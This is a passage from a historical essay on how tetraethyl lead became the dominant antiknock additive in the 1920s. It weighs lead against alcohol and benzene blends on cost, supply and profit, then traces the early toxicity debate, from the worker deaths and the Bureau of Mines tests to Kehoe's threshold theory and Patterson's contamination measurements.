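Supplying the bromine was a much bigger problem, because treating a substantial share of American gasoline would have taken 10 to 20 times the world's production. Kettering inspected a disused bromine plant in Tunisia, and a Standard Oil man went to the Dead Sea, but neither found a supply. Ethyl then spent $360,000 trying to extract bromine from seawater. It converted a cargo ship into a floating chemical plant, renamed it the *S.S. Ethyl*, and in May 1925 ran the machinery off the Carolinas for about six hours in all. The process worked, but the bromine would have cost about $1 a pound, four times the market price. The Dow Chemical Company later found a cheaper method, and a permanent plant opened on the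 North Carolina coast in January 1934.

The scarcity of a necessary ingredient did not disqualify TEL. The company paid for research to solve the shortage. Alcohol also had a supply problem, but the group's main attempt to solve it was much smaller.

### Low-percentage and high-percentage additives

Kettering described his two classes of additive to the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1919. His examples were iodine at 1 percent for the low-percentage class and benzene, a liquid made from coal, at 40 percent for the high-percentage class. He said the blend of gasoline and benzene "makes an engine operate entirely satisfactorily".

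Dividing antiknock effect by the quantity used decides between these two classes before any engine test. Benzene cannot win on this measure, even though a 40 percent blend stops the knock. Forty percent of a gallon is about 1,500 cubic centimeters of benzene, which weighs about 1,330 grams. General Motors' 1924 contracts with oil companies stated that 3 grams of Ethyl fluid per gallon would have the same effect. If all 3 grams were TEL, then TEL is about 440 times as effective as benzene by weight and about 1,800 times as effective by molecule. The 1922 trade journal's figure of 1,500 is probably a per-molecule comparison.

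A driver wants an engine that doesn't knock, at a reasonable cost per mile. The quantity of additive affects him only through the price and the energy in the tank. Quantity matters far more to a company that has to make and ship the additive. One liter of the early fluid treated about 300 gallons of gasoline, while 300 gallons of the benzene blend would have required 120 gallons of benzene.

The preference for small doses also had a technical origin. During the war, Midgley's group ranked fuels by their resistance to knock and put pure ethyl alcohol first, followed by benzene and its relatives. They still rejected alcohol and benzene as aviation fuels. Benzene freezes at about 40 °F, and the air at altitude could be as cold as −76 °F. Alcohol holds less energy than gasoline, so an airplane might have needed about a third more fuel for the same mission. The group concluded that a little of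 the right additive could let gasoline run at high compression too. This reasoning is strong for airplanes, which have to lift their fuel, but weaker for cars, which can stop to refuel.

The group still had some hope for the blends, even in airplanes. Mixing alcohol with benzene or gasoline reduced both the freezing problem and the weight penalty. Kettering and Midgley applied for a patent on a fuel of half benzene and half gasoline in January 1918 and received it in March 1919. Another inventor received a patent the same day for a fuel of half alcohol and half gasoline, with 2 percent castor oil to keep the liquids from separating.

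### The case for alcohol in 1921

In October 1921, the month the laboratory tested tetraethyl tin, Midgley drove from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol. The car's compression ratio was 7. "Alcohol has tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages," he told the meeting. He said it burned cleanly, left no carbon and did not knock at very high compression, which meant more power. But it evaporated less readily, made starting harder and was difficult to blend with gasoline without a binder. Another engineer, probably from General Motors, reported 7.5 percent more power from an alcohol blend. He said his company advised export customers to add 10 percent benzene, which helped the alcohol and gasoline mix.

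General Motors had already been adapting its cars to alcohol fuel. In early 1920 the head of its overseas marketing told Kettering that alcohol was becoming a serious matter for exports. It dissolved the lacquer on the carburetors' cork floats. Kettering replied that this was easy to fix, and the company soon changed to metal floats.

Supply was harder. Estimates of the farmland or crops that the country would need were alarming:

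- A du Pont study of 1919 found that a complete switch to alcohol would take 50 to 60 percent of the grain and sugar crop.
- Boyd calculated that it would take about 46 percent of all foodstuffs to replace the energy in the country's gasoline.
- Kettering said around 1921 that alcohol production was less than 4 percent of fuel demand, and that replacing gasoline would take over half the nation's farm area.

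All three figures are for replacing gasoline entirely. Kovarik thinks the men were considering a worst case, in which the oil ran out, and were not arguing against blends. A 30 percent blend needs far less alcohol. Alcohol has about two-thirds of gasoline's energy per gallon, so it supplies about 22 percent of the blend's energy. By Boyd's estimate, putting the blend in every American car would have taken about 10 percent of foodstuffs. That is still a lot of food, but a much smaller demand than half the farmland.

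The group hoped to avoid the problem by making alcohol from cellulose, the fibrous material in wood, straw and corn stalks. In the summer of 1920 Boyd moved to New Haven to study with Harold Hibbert, a Yale chemist who was working on the conversion. Boyd learned that the cheapest process, which used weak acid, yielded 20 gallons of alcohol from a ton of wood, but needed to yield at least 50, and possibly 60 to 65, to be profitable. A strong-acid process reached such yields but was more complex and expensive. Boyd wrote that the need justified "a large amount of further research". Midgley told the Indianapolis meeting that farm waste could supply enough alcohol for all the country's automotive equipment, but at $2 a gallon.

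Prohibition also made alcohol harder to adopt as a fuel. A network of fuel-alcohol plants would have had to keep people from drinking the product, and even a laboratory had trouble getting any. On 9 September 1921 Clements, the technical director, told the staff that they had "finally managed to secure" some grain alcohol. Most of his long memo was about guarding and accounting for it. European governments without oil of their own, by contrast, were encouraging engineers to develop alcohol fuels.

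### Comparing the three fuels

The table compares leaded gasoline with the benzene blend named in the contracts and the alcohol blend that Midgley drove on. The 30 percent alcohol blend may not have the same antiknock effect as 3 grams of TEL, since the sources don't directly equate the two. The energy figures and break-even prices are calculations, not historical measurements.

| | TEL | Benzene blend | Alcohol blend |
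|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in a gallon | About 3 grams | 40%, about 1,330 grams | 30%, about 900 grams |
| Supply in the early 1920s | Limited by bromine and by new, dangerous plants | At most 900 million gallons a year, from all US coal | About 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol a year |
| Added cost per gallon | 3 cents | 3 cents if benzene costs 7.5 cents more than gasoline | 3 cents if alcohol costs 10 cents more than gasoline |
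| Energy per gallon of fuel | Unchanged | Slightly higher | About 10% lower |
| General Motors patents | Use as an antiknock agent: applied for 1922, granted 1926 | Half benzene, half gasoline: granted 1919 | Alcohol with cracked gasoline: applied for 1920, granted 1926 |

The cost row needs some explanation. TEL is an addition to the gasoline, but alcohol and benzene replace part of it. If p is the price of the blending fuel, g the price of gasoline and f the fraction blended, the extra cost of a gallon is

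f × (p − g)

For 30 percent alcohol to cost no more than 3 cents' worth of TEL, the price of alcohol, p, can exceed the price of gasoline, g, by at most 10 cents a gallon. Cellulose alcohol, at $2 a gallon, was far above that limit. Other sources looked cheaper. Midgley estimated in May 1922 that tropical countries could make alcohol for about 7.5 cents a gallon, and a Ford official reported in 1925 that a German plant was making synthetic alcohol from coal for 10 to 20 cents. American import duties, freight and the plant's small output would all have counted against these fuels.

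High compression can make up for alcohol's lower energy. In the ideal cycle, raising the compression ratio from 4 to 7 gives about 27 percent more work from the same fuel energy. The alcohol blend has 10 percent less energy per gallon, so at the higher ratio it would give about 14 percent more work per gallon than plain gasoline in the older engine, with its ratio of 4. If TEL allowed the same compression, leaded gasoline would give the full 27 percent. Lead was therefore better than alcohol on energy per gallon, though not better than benzene.

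General Motors held patents on blends, which complicates the common explanation that it rejected alcohol because it could not patent it. But those patents covered only particular mixtures, and most of the extra money drivers paid would have gone to distillers or coal processors. Chemists had known of TEL since 1854, so General Motors could not claim to have invented it, but the company could patent TEL's use in motor fuel, which gave it control over every gallon treated with TEL.

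### The profit note of March 1923

On 2 March 1923 Midgley wrote to Kettering that he thought they could count on "a minimum of 20 percent of the gas sold in the country", with General Motors grossing 3 cents a gallon. He had very little evidence for this. Ethyl gasoline had been on sale for one month, and the public had bought 8,375 gallons, worth about $250 to the company at that rate.

Kovarik takes national sales as about 8 billion gallons a year and puts 20 percent of this at 2 billion gallons, worth $60 million. Twenty percent is actually 1.6 billion gallons, worth $48 million at 3 cents a gallon.

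He also estimates that production and distribution cost less than 1 cent a gallon, which would leave more than two-thirds of the revenue as gross profit, or over $32 million on the corrected figure. That profit looks too high for the early years. According to the company draft, General Motors paid $2 a pound for the first TEL it bought under contract and charged oil companies 1 cent per cubic centimeter. The 3 cubic centimeters in each gallon weigh about 5 grams, so the TEL alone cost about 2.2 of the 3 cents charged. That left 0.8 cents a gallon, or $13 million on 1.6 billion gallons, before other expenses. The draft's explanation is that the company expected to profit once manufacturing became cheaper, as it later did. Ethyl had accumulated a deficit of about $3 million by June 1926.

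Type Investigations (2000) accuses the companies of putting "lead, a known poison, into gasoline, for profit". Midgley's note is good evidence that he and Kettering expected to make a great deal of money from TEL and wanted to move quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the search itself, which had ended fifteen months earlier. The chemists tested lead because tin had worked, and lead would have had the highest score even if nobody had expected to profit from it. Profit better explains why the companies kept going once they knew how much trouble lead caused.

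### Iron carbonyl and better gasoline

General Motors had at least one alternative to lead among low-percentage additives. In November 1924, shortly after workers at a Standard Oil plant died from TEL poisoning, Carl Bosch gave Kettering an unnamed antiknock compound to try when they met in Germany. Kettering guessed that it was iron carbonyl, a compound of iron and carbon monoxide, and drafted an excited telegram. The engine needed about two and a half times as much of it as of TEL, but it cost only 21 cents a pound. With duty and freight, enough to replace a pound of TEL would cost 70 cents, compared with $1.16 to $1.66 for the TEL. The telegram draft ended with the word "Non-poisonous". Iron carbonyl vapor is in fact toxic, but the compound burns to iron oxide and puts no lead into the exhaust.

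Kettering was disappointed when he tried iron carbonyl in a Buick engine. It caked the spark plugs, much as TEL did without bromine, and he suspected that it interfered with the lubricating oil and wore the cylinders. The German company I.G. Farben, which Bosch represented, said in 1926 that the red coating was harmless and that no grinding occurred. Ethyl's research director, Graham Edgar, later said that a "tremendous" effort to reduce the wear had failed. Kovarik suspects that the buyer overstated the problem and the seller understated it. Iron carbonyl went on sale in Germany, Italy and elsewhere from September 1926, so it was usable to some extent, though this doesn't show how long the engines lasted.

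Refiners could also reduce knock by making better gasoline. Cracking, which breaks large oil molecules into smaller ones, produced fuel that knocked less, and so did some kinds of crude oil. The octane scale, which Edgar devised in 1926, measures a fuel's resistance to knock. He gave the value 100 to iso-octane, which hardly knocked, and 0 to normal heptane, which knocked badly. A fuel that knocks like a blend of 60 percent iso-octane and 40 percent heptane has an octane number of 60. Kovarik reports that refinery improvements raised gasoline's octane number by 20 to 30 points, while the usual dose of TEL added about 9. In 1960 Boyd himself said that better refining had been the major factor in improving engines, and Frank Howard of Standard Oil agreed.

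The Dayton chemists could hardly have found this answer with their method, because they searched only for things to put into a fuel, and this was a better way of making the fuel. Refiners did not have to choose between better refining and TEL, though, since they could add TEL to improved gasoline and get both gains. According to the company draft, TEL could also correct a weak batch after the gasoline was made.

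### "The only material available"

In April 1925, with TEL under attack after the workers' deaths, Midgley defended it before the American Chemical Society. He listed its benefits, including petroleum conservation and better mileage, and claimed that as far as science knew, TEL was "the only material available" that could produce them.

His own work contradicts this. Midgley and Boyd (1922) had written in *Detonation Characteristics of Blended Motor-Fuels* that adding benzene to gasoline greatly reduces knock and that alcohol was well known to improve combustion. In September 1922 Midgley ran an engine on a lecture platform to show chemists several cures for knock. According to Today in Science History, ordinary gasoline knocked loudly enough to be heard throughout the hall, but a benzene mixture did not knock under the same conditions. On 16 March 1923, two weeks after the profit note, he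 advised Navy fliers planning a Pacific crossing not to risk TEL, because it still caused spark plug and valve trouble, and recommended a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead.

The fuels already on sale are also evidence against his claim. In September 1925 Howard sent Kettering a list of substitutes on the market: cracked gasoline, gasoline from certain crude oils, and benzene blends. He considered the first two inferior to Standard's Ethyl gasoline but rated the benzene blends equal or superior to it. Standard's own benzene blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it. In August, General Motors' laboratory had announced "Synthol", a fuel containing benzene, alcohol and a third ingredient, which some newspapers reported as iron carbonyl and others as TEL.

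Midgley may have meant that TEL was the only practical low-percentage additive. Kettering had used a similar phrase in September 1920, when he called aniline "the only known solution to the problem", seven months after Midgley had applied to patent an alcohol blend. Colleagues in the laboratory may have understood the qualification without being told. Midgley's audience in 1925 had no reason to assume it, and he was using the claim to argue that giving up TEL would be unjustified. Kettering was more careful a month later, when he told a federal conference that alcohols and benzene's relatives allowed high compression without knock, but that ordinary gasoline, the bulk of the supply, did not. Kovarik, in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, calls the industry's denial of alternatives false, and on this evidence he is right.

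### How strong the company's case was

Kovarik argues that Kettering never intended lead to replace alcohol. On this reading, TEL was a temporary measure that would bring high-compression engines into general use, and when oil ran short, drivers would switch to alcohol in engines already suited to it. A du Pont legal history of 1936 gives this as a special motive for the research, and Midgley and Boyd wrote in September 1922 about bridging the gap until other liquid fuels became available. Kovarik adds that Kettering lost an internal struggle, and that his plan lost its purpose when oil proved plentiful and lead profitable.

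There is good evidence for the bridge, but less that Kettering lost his position over it. Ethyl's board replaced him as president in April 1925. According to the company draft, he was anxious to return to research, but Alfred Sloan, General Motors' president, had written privately that Kettering was "violently opposed" to losing control. Sloan's stated complaint, though, was about management and did not involve alcohol. He wanted the venture to have more of a business side and thought Midgley was inexperienced at running an organization.

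The company's best argument was that there wasn't enough benzene or alcohol. According to Kovarik, Boyd calculated that all the coal mined in 1920 could yield about 900 million gallons of benzene, while a national 40 percent blend would have needed 3.3 billion if gasoline demand was 8.3 billion. That demand figure may be too high, because Kovarik also writes that 900 million gallons was a fifth of the gasoline supply, which implies a total of 4.5 billion. A 40 percent blend would then have needed 1.8 billion gallons of benzene, still twice what the coal could provide. The alcohol supply fell even further short, and Prohibition made it harder to build new distilleries.

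The argument is less convincing for the market Midgley was aiming at in 1923. To treat 1.6 billion gallons, refiners would have needed 640 million gallons of benzene or 480 million of alcohol. That much benzene was within Boyd's theoretical limit but would have been hard to get, and that much alcohol was nearly five times the country's output of industrial alcohol. On Boyd's estimate of the crops, making it would also have used about 2 percent of foodstuffs. No single blend could have supplied this market quickly, but a combination of benzene where coal processors had it to sell, alcohol where it was cheap, and better refining elsewhere could have supplied a good part of it. Some of that was already happening.

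Kettering estimated in 1948 that TEL had saved more than a billion barrels of crude oil in 25 years. That would be a large benefit, but Kettering had championed TEL, and his estimate doesn't show how much blends and faster improvements in refining could have saved without lead. Nobody at General Motors appears to have made that comparison in the early 1920s. The group had good figures for dose and rough ones for supply, and lead worked at so much smaller a dose that they came to see the other questions as minor.

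Ethyl ended its exclusive contracts in the early 1930s and began selling TEL to most oil companies. In June 1933 it also offered the additive for regular gasoline, which gave refiners a cheap way to raise octane when few wanted to build new equipment. By the late 1930s nearly 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead, and benzene blends had become rare.

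## What was known about lead's toxicity, and how it was tested

Between 1922 and 1926, doctors, officials and the companies argued over whether leaded gasoline was safe, and they often confused three dangers. Concentrated TEL can kill a worker within days. Any form of lead can slowly poison people who handle it for months or years. Lead from car exhaust reaches almost everyone, in small amounts, for life. The companies saw TEL sicken and kill their own workers, and engineers eventually made the factories much safer. Exhaust lead was harder to judge because nobody had measured it and the people it harmed would not fall ill at once.

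### An old poison in a new form

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's history for the European Environment Agency, takes its title from a remark by Dioscorides, a first-century physician. In 1768 George Baker told the Royal College of Physicians that Devon's cider contained lead. He blamed the cider for the colic that broke out there every autumn. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American authority on industrial poisons, made her name with a survey of Illinois workplaces in which, according to Kovarik, she found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning.

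Most of those victims had breathed or swallowed lead as dust or fumes. TEL is a liquid that evaporates easily and dissolves in fat, so it also passes through the skin and quickly reaches the brain. Needleman and Gee report that it was evaluated as a battlefield weapon during the First World War.

TEL burns in the engine, and its lead leaves the exhaust mostly as ordinary lead compounds. A death in a TEL factory was therefore weak evidence about the danger of exhaust, as the companies often pointed out. But cars would emit the kind of lead that doctors already knew well.

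### The warnings of 1922

According to Kovarik, four experts sent Midgley alarming letters in 1922. One was Robert Wilson of MIT, whose arrangement of the elements Midgley had pasted onto his pegboard. The others were Reid Hunt of Harvard, Yandell Henderson of Yale and Charles Kraus, whom Kovarik places at Potsdam in Germany. Kraus, who had long experience with TEL, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and blamed it for the death of a senior colleague. Henderson, an expert on car exhaust, turned down an offer to study TEL for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

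The Public Health Service heard about TEL that October, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the assistant surgeon general, A. M. Stimson, of "a serious menace to the public health" (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). Clark said that early production had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning. He also predicted that on busy streets the lead oxide dust would probably stay near the ground, where people would breathe it.

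Stimson wanted the Service to run its own experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and said ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He recommended asking industry for data. His plan amounted to testing leaded gasoline on the public. Such a test can only reveal harm that appears quickly and has an obvious cause.

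On 20 December Surgeon General Hugh Cumming wrote to Pierre du Pont, General Motors' chairman, to ask whether the companies had considered public health, noting that lead poisoning often comes from taking in tiny amounts every day. Midgley answered on 30 December that the question had received "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken". But he expected the average street to be so free of lead that nobody could detect it or its absorption.

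Midgley had much better evidence about the danger to workers. Four weeks earlier he had told a Cornell chemist, who was doing analyses for the laboratory, that a year's work with TEL might give some of his men a slight case of painter's colic, an old name for a symptom of lead poisoning. He called this "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it".

Midgley himself was poisoned that winter. Kovarik reports that Midgley and three other laboratory employees had digestive trouble, low body temperature and reduced blood pressure. In January 1923 Midgley declined speaking invitations because, after about a year's work with organic lead, his lungs were affected and he needed fresh air. He went to Miami to recover and telegraphed his suggestions for the fuel's recipe from there. In February he wrote to an oil industry engineer that the exhaust did not contain enough lead to worry about,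 but that "fanatical health cranks" might cause legislation.

### How much lead would reach the streets

Midgley could have estimated the lead in the exhaust without an experiment. Nine weeks after he answered the Surgeon General, he made his sales estimate, which works out at about 1.6 billion gallons of treated gasoline a year. At 3 grams of TEL per gallon, the total is

1.6 billion × 3 grams = 4.8 billion grams, or 4,800 tonnes of TEL a year.

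A lead atom weighs 207 units and a whole TEL molecule weighs 323, so lead makes up 64 percent of the compound:

4,800 tonnes × 0.64 ≈ 3,100 tonnes of lead a year.

The figure rises to about 5,100 tonnes at the 3 cubic centimeters, or about 5 grams, that Midgley had suggested from Miami. Some of the lead would stay in engines and exhaust pipes for a while, but lead is an element and does not break down, so each year's lead would add to what was already in the dust and soil.

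This arithmetic gives only the amount of lead released. Finding out how much people would absorb would have required measuring street air, dust and blood over several years. But 3,100 tonnes is hard to reconcile with Midgley's confidence that nobody would be able to detect the lead. None of his letters quoted by Kovarik or by Rosner and Markowitz includes such a calculation.

In 1925, Henderson warned of hundreds of thousands of pounds of lead in the streets of every major city. Midgley's sales estimate implies 3,100 tonnes of lead a year, or 6.8 million pounds, so a city with a twentieth of the country's traffic would have received about 340,000 pounds. On that estimate, Henderson's figure was reasonable for the largest cities but too high for most.

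### The deaths at Dayton, Deepwater and Bayway

Three plants made or packed TEL between 1923 and 1925, and men died at all of them. The death counts in the table come from Kovarik's 1994 paper. The illness figures are less certain because they come from hospital counts, the *New York Times* and Midgley's statements to the press.

| Plant | Output of TEL per day | Deaths | Other men affected |
|---|---|---|---|
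| General Motors, Dayton, Ohio | 7 gallons | 2, in April 1924 | More than 50 under observation |
| du Pont, Deepwater, New Jersey | 100 gallons in 1923, 700 by August 1924, more in 1925 | 8, from September 1923 to March 1925 | Over 300 cases of poisoning |
| Standard Oil, Bayway, New Jersey | 100 gallons | 5, in October 1924 | 35 to 44 |

This count of 15 deaths is probably too low. A du Pont history of 1936 put the total at 17, and in 2005 Kovarik raised his count to at least 19.

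Workers at Deepwater called the plant the "House of Butterflies" because poisoned men hallucinated insects and snatched at them. Frank Durr, a 37-year-old who had worked for du Pont since he was 12, was the first to die. The local newspaper did not report his death, and its editor later told the *Times* that du Pont suppressed news about the plant.

The companies were in a hurry. Irénée du Pont, who ran the chemical company, had told his technical director to treat the plant "like a war order" because every day saved was an advantage over competitors. No more workers died there from September 1923 until the summer of 1924. That summer, output rose from about 200 gallons a day to 700, and three men died.

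Standard built its plant at Bayway in under three months. Its process used ethyl chloride at higher temperatures and pressures than du Pont's bromine process. Workers unbolted the reaction vessel between stages, which released concentrated fumes, and scraped the steaming residue through a grate with shovels. The danger shocked du Pont engineers when they visited in September 1924, but Standard's people dismissed their warnings. Five men died within weeks of the visit. According to Rosner and Markowitz, 40 of the plant's 49 workers died or became severely ill.

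The companies blamed the workers. Kettering said that the men at Dayton threw TEL at each other and called anyone who was careful a sissy. At a press conference on 30 October 1924, Midgley washed his hands in TEL and said he was taking no chance whatever. But the county prosecutor believed that many of the Bayway men did not know of the danger and that nobody had told some of them to wear masks or rubber gloves. Du Pont's engineers had also condemned the equipment before the deaths, which the workers' carelessness can't explain.

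Letters between the executives show that they knew of the hazard before the Bayway deaths. Two weeks after the deaths, Sloan wrote that nothing had emerged that they had not known months earlier, "when we sat around the table and analyzed the hazard". In August 1924 a committee of company doctors had sent Sloan a highly cautionary report. Irénée du Pont reassured him that nitroglycerin was more hazardous to make than tetraethyl lead, and that exhaust would produce only a fraction of the lead dust that came off worn paint. Kovarik does not say what measurements, if any, du Pont had to support the claim about dust.

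Enclosing the manufacturing process made it much safer for workers but did nothing about the lead in exhaust. Du Pont's engineers enclosed the process after four more deaths in early 1925, and nobody else died in the manufacturing area until an incident in the late 1950s killed eight people.

### The Bureau of Mines tests

General Motors expected the public to distrust a safety study of its own, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. A bureau chemist, A. C. Fieldner, had advised against taking the work in June 1923, because the results promised to be doubtful and the bureau was likely to get into trouble with one commercial interest or another. The two sides signed an agreement that September anyway. Rosner and Markowitz traced how the company gained more control over what the bureau could publish:

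- In September 1923 the bureau agreed not to issue its usual press and progress reports while the work was under way.
- In June 1924 General Motors won the right to see all manuscripts before publication, for comment and criticism.
- About two months later the new Ethyl corporation asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the bureau accepted. This gave the company a veto.

Bureau staff also wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their own correspondence, in case a letter leaked to the newspapers.

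The researchers ran a small Delco engine, supplied by General Motors, on leaded gasoline and exposed animals to its exhaust. One dog gave birth to five healthy puppies in the test chamber. In July 1924, despite the ban on early publicity, Graham Edgar told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning even from prolonged exposure to exhaust. The bureau published its preliminary findings on 31 October, the day after the fifth Bayway worker died, and called the danger of lead accumulating in the streets "seemingly remote".

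Critics at Harvard found the experiment fundamentally flawed because the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up in them. The experiment therefore excluded the hazard Clark had warned about two years earlier, dust on busy streets. It could show that breathing diluted exhaust for a while did not obviously poison healthy animals, but not what would happen to people who lived with the dust.

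Needleman and Gee add that the bureau used too few animals and exposed them for too short a time. Both faults make slow poisoning easy to miss. Cecil Drinker, who edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, called the report inadequate. Hamilton wanted a public body "beyond suspicion" to investigate, and Henderson objected that the experimental conditions were unsuited to the real question. The company's veto made the report harder to trust, but even an independent team would have learned little about street dust from the same animal experiments.

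### The conference of May 1925

New York City, New Jersey and several other places banned leaded gasoline after Bayway. Cumming called a one-day conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, and more than 100 people attended. The organizers had considered presentations on other antiknock agents but decided to discuss only the danger of lead.

Frank Howard of Standard Oil argued that motor fuel was essential to civilization and that TEL, an "apparent gift of God", would save petroleum. He asked whether the industry should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments and others had not. Robert Kehoe was a young physiologist from the University of Cincinnati whom Kettering had hired to study the Dayton poisonings. Speaking for the companies, he said they would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone could show an actual danger, but would not discard so useful a product because of opinions.

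Henderson wanted the opposite rule, writing privately to the Bureau of Mines that nobody should introduce such a substance for general use until it was proved harmless. He also predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. Rosner and Markowitz place that forecast at the conference, while *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* traces it to a speech he gave a month earlier. Hamilton accepted that a company could control conditions inside a factory, but asked "how are you going to control the whole country?"

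Most public health officials at the conference sided with neither Henderson nor Hamilton. They thought it unfair to ban a valuable product without proof of harm, especially if the country was running out of oil. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, though few people knew it, argued that 27 months of sales should already have poisoned some people if the fuel were dangerous.

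Hayhurst's argument works for a poison that acts quickly but not for one that accumulates. A doctor at the conference had evidence of this from treating 39 of the Bayway men. He found that some had lead in their stools but no symptoms or signs that an examination could detect, so city death statistics could not have recorded them.

Hayhurst privately agreed with a colleague who thought lead had "no business in the human body". But he feared that human progress could not continue under such a rule, since the same objection applied to gasoline and many other poisons. This was the strongest argument for letting sales continue, because society does accept many hazards in exchange for benefits. Nobody knew even roughly how large the hazard from leaded gasoline was, however, so nobody could judge whether its benefits justified it.

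### The study of 252 men

At the end of the conference, Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of university scientists to investigate. In Dayton and Cincinnati, researchers examined 252 men in five groups.

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using gasoline without lead | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Garage and filling station workers, gasoline without lead | 21 |
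| Garage and filling station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in two plants with serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The researchers found no outright lead poisoning among the drivers and garage workers. Some who used leaded gasoline had stippling, small dots in the red blood cells that are a sign of lead's effects. A quarter of the exposed men had more than a milligram of lead in fecal samples, but that was little compared with the workers in the lead plants. Decades later the toxicologist Jerome Nriagu reviewed the report for Kovarik and roughly estimated that the most affected garage workers had 50 to 100 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. (Kovarik's paper prints "milliliter", which would be a hundred times as much and can hardly be right.)

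The study was too small to rule out a serious problem. If none of 134 exposed men has a disease, the true rate among similar men could still be as high as about 2.2 percent (3 ÷ 134) at the 95 percent confidence level, or 22,000 cases in a million people. The researchers also examined only working men, and leaded gasoline had been on sale for less than three years. If exhaust lead was spreading through Dayton's streets, the drivers who used unleaded gasoline were breathing it too, which would have hidden part of the difference between the groups.

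The committee relied on a figure from Ethyl for the general public's exposure. According to Kovarik, Edgar's laboratory could not find 70 percent of the lead in the exhaust and concluded that it must have stayed in the engine. Half the remainder was in the crankcase oil. An engine that burned 500 gallons a year would take in about 960 grams of lead, so on Edgar's figure about 670 grams would stay inside it every year. Ethyl added bromine to its fluid to prevent such deposits. Some lead does collect in a new engine, but it could not keep building up for long.

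Hunt, now a committee member, used Edgar's result to make what he called a very tentative estimate that traffic would put about 0.02 micrograms of lead in a cubic meter of air. A government survey of three cities in 1961 found 1.4 to 25 micrograms, 70 to 1,250 times as much. Traffic had grown a great deal by then, which accounts for part of the gap, but nobody had checked Hunt's estimate by measuring the air on a street.

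In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations governed its sale and use. Knowing that their evidence was limited, its members warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. They urged Congress to pay for further studies under the Surgeon General and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The investigation lapsed anyway, sales resumed, and the companies cited the report as evidence that ethyl gasoline was safe.

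### Robert Kehoe and the burden of proof

Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Ethyl, General Motors and du Pont had set up the laboratory with an initial gift of $130,000. Almost all American research on leaded gasoline over the next 40 years came from the companies or scientists they paid. The committee had asked for further studies to be publicly funded and directed. Kehoe said that because the committee had found no immediate danger, industry should pay for the studies and the Public Health Service should supervise them.

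Under the rule Kehoe had proposed in 1925, sales would continue until somebody proved harm. His laboratory had most of the money for finding out. It also supplied a theory that made proof difficult, which Kovarik sums up in four claims:

1. People naturally absorb lead.
2. The body has ways to cope with it.
3. Below a certain threshold, lead does no harm.
4. The public is far below that threshold.

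If critics found lead in ordinary people, Kehoe could answer that it was natural or, if the levels were higher than usual, that the people had no symptoms. To refute him, critics had to show harm in people who seemed healthy, and few scientists outside the industry had the money to try.

Kehoe's evidence that lead was natural came first from a single factory, where he found lead both in men who handled TEL and in men with other jobs. He concluded that its presence could not mean much. Critics replied that the second group was probably breathing TEL too. Kehoe came to accept this and looked for people far from any industry. He chose a farming village outside Mexico City, where he again found lead in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta. But a village without factories can still have sources of lead such as pottery glaze, as Needleman and Gee's list of sources suggests. Kehoe's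 findings therefore showed that lead was common but did not establish that it was natural.

He looked for the threshold by having volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or even years. This work produced the limits that doctors used until about 1980, which were 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children. A doctor could expect to notice symptoms at these levels. Experiments on adult volunteers could not show whether a smaller amount slowed a child's learning.

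### Clair Patterson's measurements

The most damaging challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to find the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so he needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. His results kept coming out wrong because lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair contaminated his samples, and he had to develop very strict methods to keep it out.

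Those methods let Patterson ask how much lead was present before people began spreading it. Earlier researchers had used contaminated equipment to measure lead in an already polluted environment, and had mistaken the results for natural levels. In a 1965 paper, Patterson reported that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and he argued that Americans were suffering from chronic exposure. Kehoe, one of the reviewers, considered him "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it.

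Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Kehoe said his studies had shown that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem. Patterson attacked health agencies for working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. He lost research funding, and oil industry members of a university board pressed his dean to dismiss him. He found other support and studied polar ice and ocean sediment, where layers formed after the industrial revolution contained far more lead than those below them. According to Needleman and Gee, later researchers found that eight centuries of Greek and Roman mining and smelting left at most 15 percent as much lead in Greenland's ice as lead additives had left since the 1930s.

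Patterson's measurements refuted Kehoe's first claim, that ordinary levels of lead were natural. Patterson also argued that those levels were harmful, but his measurements didn't show this and he had less evidence for it. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who later co-wrote the European history, collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth retain lead from earlier years while blood mainly reflects recent exposure. After allowing for social class and other differences, his team found that children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance. Scientists working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, but two official reviews upheld his work, and researchers in other countries found similar results.

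### The phase-out and the health burden

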